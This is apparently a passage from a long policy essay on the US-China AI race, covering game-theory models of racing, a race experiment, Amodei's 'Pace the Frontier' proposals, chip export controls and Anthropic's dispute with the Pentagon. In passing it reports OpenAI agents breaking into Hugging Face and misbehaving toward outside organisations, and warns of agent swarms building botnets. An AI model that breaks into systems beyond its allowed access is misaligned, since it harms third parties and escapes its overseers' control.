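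*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar calculation for an agreement between states that uses checks built into AI chips. It assumes at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and a moderate benefit from winning. Cheating would then look rational only if a state had odds of about three to one that it could win that way, and quick detection would make such odds unlikely. If the benefit were somewhat larger, cheating would become extremely tempting.

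The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profits, so a disaster matters to them only because it would end those profits. If they also cared about the people it would kill, they would find pacing easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but a government usually can't measure what it wants as easily as a firm can measure profit.

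### How much of the racing comes from the contest

A developer might race because it wants to beat its rivals, or because much of the danger falls on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these two causes. In its model, three AI companies compete during the period between AI that can automate software engineering for AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts half its computing power into making its AI more capable, and they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 6%.

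Gan then removes each cause from the model. Removing the contest, so that a company's chance of winning the commercial prize no longer depends on its speed, cuts the risk from 75% to 12% and closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if Gan first makes each company count all of the danger its own research creates, instead of a third of it, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two causes reinforce each other because a company that ignores most of the danger will do more to win, so the order in which Gan removes them matters.

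| Share of the gap due to the contest | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

These percentages are uncertain because they depend on assumed inputs. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs. Gan also assumed that companies would put half their computing power into this research, then chose how strongly the contest rewards speed so that the model would produce that share. In the model, the contest therefore accounts for whatever the other causes leave unexplained. This gives a reason to think the contest matters a great deal if companies race this fast, but the model does not measure how much the contest matters in the real industry.

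Gan's main calculation doesn't include countries. The three companies could all be American and still race, so a dangerous race doesn't require national hostility. An expert with purely national values would have good reason to support a common rule for American companies, as long as it didn't let a foreign rival overtake them.

Restraint by one company would reduce the risk only about a quarter as much as a rule for all three. If one company slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk would fall to 57%.

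### An experiment on falling behind

In models, people pursue their interests consistently. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a new technology. Their analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won a £2 prize, and tied players split it. A player who won or tied could then lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen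 unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Participants chose the unsafe option 56% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and 64% of the time in a group added later, where the maximum was 10%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They had also expected each person's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

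The opponent's previous move was a much better predictor. If the opponent had played unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a participant would too roughly doubled. Participants who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third.

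The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han tested for this effect only after their original predictions had failed. It was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among participants who had just played unsafe themselves, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The effect of the opponent's choice is stronger, but it came from the same unplanned analysis, and the design cannot prove that one player's choice caused the next.

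The players were anonymous strangers competing for £2, with no country to defend, and they still chose the dangerous option more than half the time. So people don't need much enmity to race. But the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment cannot show whether people would gamble as readily with the lives of millions of others. It also cannot show whether a government with months to think would choose the same way as a person with two minutes.

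### What the models leave out

In all these models, the players are teams, companies or states, and other people, such as those in Kenya, matter only if a player cares about them. Gan's common rule, for example, maximises the companies' joint payoff, which excludes the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefits customers get from AI. A cosmopolitan would want to count both, and might choose a different pace.

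The simple comparison between racing and an agreement also leaves out the effect of enmity on danger. In the race model, if two teams don't know their capabilities, μ is 1.28 and both have an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%. It rises to 36% if both raise their enmity to 1, and falls to zero if both lower it to 0.64. An expert who persuades the American government that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe may therefore make the race more dangerous, even if the expert is right about China. Chinese experts who describe an American victory this way could have the same effect.

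The formula also assumes that an expert will accept any risk if the expected result is good enough. On these figures, almost anyone who only weighs outcomes would race, even though racing at a 6% risk instead of accepting an agreement at a 5% risk adds about 82 million expected deaths. Someone who accepts the consent premise could still refuse to race, however bad they thought a rival's victory would be.

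## Slowing AI development when a rival may not

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and governments had to decide whether to slow down when a rival might not, the choice that the race models describe. Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

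Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had long favoured fast AI development. But OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman now thinks AI companies may have to pace development so that society can prepare for new capabilities.

### Amodei's plan and its condition

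Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a plan in September and gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Amodei wrote that it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

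The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Embedded evaluators: every frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this, because it raises legal problems.
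3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei did not propose halting training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought the models of 2026 were worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

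According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), the plan allows democracies to slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger for the United States and the world" for two reasons. Chinese developers would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If their AI did stay under control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

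An expert with cosmopolitan values could share the first worry, while the second is mainly about democracies, so people with either loyalty could accept the condition. But it makes the length of the slowdown depend on how far behind China is, even though the need for one depends on how much safety work remains. If that work takes three years and China is eight months behind, the condition allows a slowdown of only eight months.

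Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead consists of. An American company could have the best model while China used AI in more factories and hospitals. Even with a better model, a country needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to produce drones. Bauschard thinks a lead matters if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as a cyberattack on weapons and infrastructure. This criticism is fair, because nobody can follow a rule about using up a lead without knowing how to measure the lead.

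Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI will obey China. That is a little unfair, since Amodei's two reasons cover both possibilities. But Bauschard also asks why the United States would still control its own AI if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else in national power, and that is harder to answer.

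### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is eight months ahead and both sides could develop AI equally fast. If the leader drops to half speed while its rival stays at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 16 months. In that time the leader makes only eight months' progress, so it has delayed the frontier by eight months.

A different speed changes how long the lead lasts but not the total delay.

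| Leader's speed | Time until the rival draws level | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 32 months | 8 months |
| Half | 16 months | 8 months |
| One quarter | About 11 months | 8 months |
| Stopped | 8 months | 8 months |

A leader with a lead of L months that runs at a fraction s of full speed loses 1 − s months of its lead each month, so the lead lasts L / (1 − s) months. By then, the leader has delayed AI development by (1 − s) × L / (1 − s) = L months. After that, the rival's speed determines how fast AI advances. If the rival doesn't slow down, the delay can't exceed the lead.

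An eight-month lead therefore can't provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. He also hoped that coordinated pacing would give developers this time without sacrificing America's lead, but in this example any time America gains by slowing down shortens its lead. America can have the extra time and keep its lead only if China also slows down or was slower to begin with.

China might slow down without agreeing to, if its developers make progress partly by copying American models. Let c be the share of the rival's progress that comes from copying, and suppose that this share slows in step with the leader. With c at one half, a leader at half speed brings its rival down to three-quarters speed. The lead then lasts 32 months and the delay is 16. The general formula is:

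delay = L / (1 − c)

A third of the rival's progress would have to come from copying for an eight-month lead to allow a year's delay, and two-thirds for a two-year delay. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this effect of copying as part of the case for slowing US development.

The formula is probably too generous. A rival eight months behind can still copy the leader's existing models, so it might not slow down until it had nearly caught up. The extra delay would then come only after the lead was gone, which would matter a great deal to someone who wants America ahead but hardly at all to someone who wants the whole world to have more time.

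An expert who wants America to keep a margin will also favor a shorter delay. If America must keep four months of its eight-month lead, it can delay for four months, assuming no copying. Timing matters too, because America can use each month of its lead only once. Amodei's point about bacteria suggests slowing down late, when the models that researchers can study most resemble the dangerous ones. But by then, progress may be too fast for anyone to control.

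### The American advantage in computing power

The real lead may well be shorter than eight months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, puts the American lead in research at a few months. Parrack considers pacing from the standpoint of American national security and still concludes that the United States can do it, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

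A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research speed does not rise in proportion to computing power, and Parrack estimates that this advantage makes the American company about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable AI. If so, the eight-month example greatly understates how long the lead would last. At half speed, the American company would still move at 95% of the Chinese company's speed, so a lead worth eight months of Chinese progress would last more than 13 years.

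That is hard to believe as a forecast. If American companies did research almost twice as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should have been growing quickly, but it was still only a few months in October 2026. Either the speed advantage is smaller than Parrack's estimate, or Chinese developers make up the difference by copying, stealing or smuggling. Copying would be better news for supporters of a slowdown.

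Parrack also argues that rushing is less efficient than it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A slower pace would also give American companies time to protect their models from foreign spies, since a lead isn't worth much if a rival can steal the best model overnight.

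Even if the two countries' models became equally good, America could run about nine times as many copies as China. If China spent half its computing power on research and America matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else, including military work. Parrack considers several ways America could lose this advantage. For example, Beijing might make its companies pool their chips while American companies went on competing, or export controls might break down.

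Parrack's argument gives an expert with purely national values a reason to support slowing down. The resulting policy would make people in other countries safer from loss of control of AI, but it would also leave them facing an enormous American advantage in the use of AI. A Chinese reader may therefore find this version of pacing less reassuring than an American reader would.

### Calls for a longer halt

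On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. For the speed limit, he suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve its future models.

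Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland supported the testing and evaluator requirements and called the waiting period promising, but thought the plan as a whole was far too weak. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary.

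Lifland also estimated how much the waiting period would slow AI development if the government imposed it in January 2027 and applied it to every improvement in a model. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day period, which Anthropic had just adopted as an experiment, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in place throughout. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model with a wide range of possible results.

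All these delays fit within an eight-month lead, so Amodei's main proposal for domestic law would meet his own condition about China. With a lead of only three months, the longer waiting period would be too much.

Like Amodei, Lifland makes slowing down conditional on China, but he would apply the condition after negotiations instead of before them. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty. It should resume only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can "without losing to China".

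This plan puts negotiators under a deadline. If China keeps its speed, a complete pause would use up an eight-month lead in eight months, and arms control talks have often taken years. With a three-month lead, the deadline would be almost impossible to meet. An American pause might also work against Lifland's aim, because a Chinese government that wanted to overtake America would have a strong reason to prolong the talks. On the other hand, a pause that gives up part of America's lead is much more convincing than a statement of concern. Which effect would be stronger depends on what China's leaders want, and neither side in this dispute has good evidence about that.

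### Objections to slowing down and to who decides

Other critics thought that even Amodei's plan went too far. In the *UnHerd* article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump, whose instincts on technology he considered often correct. The headline is partly right, because if China does not slow down, it gains a month for every month by which America slows. But a slowdown shorter than America's lead would still leave America ahead. Someone who objects to such a slowdown must think that America needs its whole lead, that nobody can measure the lead well enough to give up part of it safely, or that the safety work is not worth losing part of the lead.

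In his second essay, Amodei replied to such critics that the United States has other ways of restraining China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts Amodei's belief that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

Racing ahead also carries security risks. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. An expert with purely national values should weigh this danger against the danger of falling behind when judging how large a lead to seek.

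A further group of critics objected less to slowing down than to letting companies decide how to do it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere but points out that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. (Anthropic went ahead with the sale on 19 November. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would delay its own.)

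Karpf mainly criticizes the idea of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Karpf also argues that evaluators paid well by Anthropic's funders would not be independent, and that those earning a fifth of what the company's engineers earn would eventually apply for engineering jobs there.

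Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, object to the second step, calling the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Competitors who agree to slow down together could be protecting the public or their profits, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which.

The proposals in Amodei's second essay would meet some of these objections. They would make embedded evaluators compulsory, have government agencies or licensed organisations test models, and let the government block a dangerous model before a company released it or even used it internally. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and said that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Karpf would probably reply that a company that helps write the law can still shape it in its own favour.

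Patriots and cosmopolitans can take the same side in this dispute. A patriot may not want a private company to decide how much of the country's lead to give up, and a cosmopolitan may not want it to decide how much risk the world should bear.

### Washington and Beijing, September to December

During this debate, the American and Chinese governments took some small steps together. Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The agreement resembles an early stage of MIRI's path to a treaty. It lets one government warn the other about an escaped system, but it does not slow AI development in either country.

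*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and had begun to call all AI "super intelligence", so the White House did not mean only systems far better than humans. During the visit, Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

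On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

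Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord included something close to the first of Amodei's three steps but did not address the other two. Basu summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. An official who feared falling behind China could therefore support it without slowing development.

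Trump was much less willing to take the third step. On 2 October, a week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down such calls despite the progress with Xi. The two decisions can be reconciled, since a government might want an emergency telephone line to its rival but refuse to let the rival influence how fast it develops AI. Amodei praised the incident channel in his November essay but insisted that America keep its export controls.

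On 6 December, Amodei stated his position on a pause more exactly, saying that if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes, we should do it" (The News International, *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). He thought such a pause was very unlikely, especially a long one, but he thought governments should try.

A week earlier he had called pausing undesirable. The two statements are consistent if his strongest reason against a pause was that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because a verified pause that included China would remove that reason. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and the belief that people can build it safely, would still apply, but apparently they were not enough for him to refuse a pause that everyone observed. He was also not waiting for a larger American lead, as someone who valued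 the lead for its own sake might have been.

Amodei thought a different outcome was more realistic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). Democracies would slow China with security measures and export controls, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. Neither side would have to trust the other or care about humanity. But because of the security dilemma, Chinese leaders might respond to the controls by speeding up development instead of limiting it.

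China's foreign ministry replied on 8 December. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for "genuine multilateralism" and for a global framework based on broad consensus that would keep AI "safe, reliable and under control". She said countries should promptly improve their measures to prevent AI from getting out of control. In the remarks The News International quotes, she neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

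Supporters of global cooperation may find this somewhat encouraging, since the ministry mentioned loss of control and did not dismiss the idea. But a framework that needs broad consensus would take much longer to negotiate than a deal between two governments. China may also have a reason to avoid a simple pause, because if everyone stopped at once, America would keep its lead in models and still have nine times China's computing power.

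### What each loyalty can accept

Experts with different loyalties could support several of these measures together, though often for different reasons.

| Measure | Cosmopolitan values | National-security values |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside every American company | Acceptable, as protection for everyone | Acceptable, if the evaluators don't leak secrets to rivals |
| A channel for reporting incidents to China | Acceptable | Acceptable |
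| Slowing by less than the American lead | Acceptable, but perhaps too little | Acceptable, if enough of the lead remains |
| Slowing by more than the lead while China continues | Acceptable, if the delay protects people more than a Chinese lead would harm them | Acceptable only if losing control is a greater danger to the country than falling behind |
| A verified pause that includes China | Acceptable, if the danger outweighs the benefits that people would have to wait for | Acceptable, and it would keep America ahead |

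Amodei, Lifland and Parrack each supported slowing down to some degree even without a treaty, and none of them wanted China to overtake the United States as a result. They agreed on this even though Parrack argued only from American security and Lifland mainly wanted to prevent AI that could destroy humanity. They disagreed mainly about facts: how long the safety work would take, how large the lead was and whether China would make a deal. Leavy and Trump opposed slowing down, but this does not show that their values are different, because someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely has little reason to give up any of the lead, whether they want to protect the nation or humanity.

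The two loyalties would be much harder to reconcile if America used up its lead, the talks failed and the safety work was still unfinished. Under both Amodei's condition and Lifland's fallback plan, democracies would then speed up again. An expert with national values could support this if they feared Chinese domination enough, and so could a cosmopolitan who thought Chinese developers would be more reckless than American ones. But anyone who accepts the consent premise would have to oppose the American project even then, because Chinese recklessness would not mean that countries such as Kenya had consented to it.

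In the November essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely. He did not make this promise conditional on what China did.

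## Sharing safety research, restricting chips and working for the military

Few experts will ever decide how fast a country develops AI, but many more have to decide whether to work with Chinese colleagues, which chip rules to support, what to let an army do with their model, or whom to tell about a dangerous discovery. Experts can lose money, contracts or influence through these choices, so the choices are somewhat better evidence of loyalty than signing an open letter. But experts with the same values often choose differently because they disagree about the facts.

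### Safety research with rivals

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. American officials didn't need to care about Russians to do this, since an accidental explosion could have started a war. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask where the United States and China could share AI safety research on similar terms. The 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio and two researchers from RAND. They describe four risks of working with a rival:

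1. The research could make AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, and this improves the model's performance as well as its safety.
2. It could help the rival catch up.
3. It could expose other national secrets. Researchers who study how AI might attack a country's computer networks may need to know where those networks are weak.
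4. It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that the two sides build together.

They then rate four areas of research for each risk.

| | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposed secrets | Chances to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
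| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They do best because experts from both countries would mostly be writing down what they already know. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an alert system that would also benefit from a common definition, because neither government can reliably report an incident until both agree on what counts as one.

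Verification means checking a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. The two sides can agree beforehand on what inspectors may learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still notice how its security works, and a rival that helped design the checks could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

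Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are riskier to share because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as one such simple trick and greatly improved performance on many tasks. Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster, is risky because people can use it for almost anything.

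These ratings are judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not estimate the benefits of cooperating in each area. An expert's loyalty also affects how much each column matters to them. Someone who fears loss of control and favours neither country would worry most about making AI more capable everywhere. Someone who wants America ahead would worry more about helping China catch up. Both could support work on protocols, because the risk is rated minimal in every column.

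People loyal to humanity and people loyal to the nation are more likely to disagree about evaluations. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment called sharing tests for dangerous abilities one of the most valuable things that talks with China could achieve. Its rule of thumb was that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. Someone with either loyalty could accept that trade. But nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely, and the rule doesn't cover a technique that improves both by 20%.

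A safer Chinese model can also be more useful, because an army is more likely to rely on an AI system that does what its commanders want. An American who wants military superiority might therefore prefer China's systems to stay unreliable. Someone who mainly fears an accidental war would want the opposite, even if they cared only about Americans.

In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue for safety cooperation on the grounds of national interest. They argue that America can benefit from it without trusting China, sharing its frontier models or slowing down. AI-enabled cyberattacks can spread through third countries, shared software and global supply chains, so an incident that began in a Chinese laboratory could harm an American hospital. China has the same interest in containing attacks that begin in America.

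This argument is sound and requires no concern for anyone in China, but it justifies only cooperation that protects Americans. An expert with purely national values would have little reason to help China prevent an AI accident that would hurt only Chinese people.

Some former American officials gave an even more national reason for talking, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They said discussions about AI safety would show Washington what progress China was making and where it was vulnerable. Chinese officials could learn the same things about America. If either side came mainly to gather intelligence, both would probably say less, and the talks would do less for safety.

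Researchers have been more willing than governments to cooperate internationally. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Researchers also choose foreign co-authors for their expertise, so a joint paper isn't proof of cosmopolitan values.

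### Chip export controls

Supporters of a democratic lead want export controls because computing power is what China lacks most. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that China has more than enough skilled engineers to build very powerful AI but lacks scale. The United States hopes to slow those engineers down by denying them the best chips. The essay also argues that Washington cannot hold China back indefinitely, so the controls can at best delay its progress.

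The idea of restricting chips came partly from people who worried about anyone misusing AI. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review by an opponent of the controls, traces it partly to AI safety researchers who had identified computing power as a key factor by 2018. The focus moved to China in 2021 and 2022, and the Biden administration introduced sweeping controls in October 2022. The essay names the Center for Security and Emerging Technology as an early promoter of this approach. One of the centre's major donors was Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Dustin Moskovitz is prominent in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible for people wherever they live. If this account is right, donors with broadly cosmopolitan values helped to pay for the thinking behind a national policy.

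A cosmopolitan might support chip export controls because they could delay the Chinese government's use of AI against its own people. The controls could also give the whole world more time, but only if America used its longer lead to slow down.

The Cairo Review essay makes four main objections:

- The controls have disrupted chip companies at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and China has retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals.
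- Their designers ignore the good that AI could do in China, for example in medicine and climate science.
- They block an international safety regime, which cannot work without China.
- They raise the danger that Beijing will act against Taiwan, where factories make American companies' most advanced chips.

Of the objections, the one about benefits depends most on values. A delay in discovering a cancer drug harms Chinese patients, and an expert with purely national values can ignore that harm. A cosmopolitan has to count it, though refusing to sell someone a chip is less serious than exposing them to a new danger. The essay probably overstates how certain this harm is when it calls the leading Chinese AI developers civilian, with little or no connection to the army. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had cut off Chinese firms, some of which the Pentagon had designated as Chinese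 military companies.

American chip controls were in force when the United States and China agreed on their AI dialogue and incident channel in September 2026, which weakens the claim that controls block cooperation. China might have agreed to more without the controls.

Critics have also argued that the controls don't work. In April 2026 Sebastian Mallaby, just back from a reporting trip to four Chinese cities, called the race a dead heat. According to *Op-Ed: For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026), Mallaby found that Chinese companies were getting round the controls by renting computing power in foreign data centres, and concluded that Washington should work with Beijing on safety. The American government saw the same fact as a reason for stricter controls.

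Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. This is one company's forecast at second hand, but it suggests that rented chips mattered a great deal and that taking them away could lengthen the American lead.

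Renting chips to Chinese customers has a safety advantage over selling them, because the owner of a data centre can monitor how customers use the chips and cut them off, whereas America cannot control a chip once it reaches China. A cosmopolitan might therefore prefer monitored renting to a ban, since Chinese hospitals could use the chips for research while inspectors looked for dangerous training runs. An expert who wanted America to have the largest possible lead would dislike this, because even peaceful use would help Chinese companies grow.

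Most experts who disagree about chip controls differ on whether the controls slow China, how Beijing will react and whether America will use the extra time for safety. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He now supports the controls and says they are a way to avoid a close race, so his new position does not prove that his values have changed.

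### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic worked closely with the American military before the two fell out. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

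In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei (2026) refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and accused the company of putting American lives at risk. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even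 business unrelated to the military.

Courts reached different results under two laws. The district court in California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

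The federal appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to pause the other designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

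The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic cannot interfere with a model that the Pentagon is already using but does decide how to train the next one. The same is true of every other AI supplier, so the risk from how future models are trained doesn't by itself explain why the government singled out Anthropic.

Each side claimed to be defending the country. Amodei told CBS News that America had to defend itself "from autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia", according to Fortune (2026). The statement of 26 February presented Anthropic's support for chip controls and its refusal to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party as ways of defending America's lead. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

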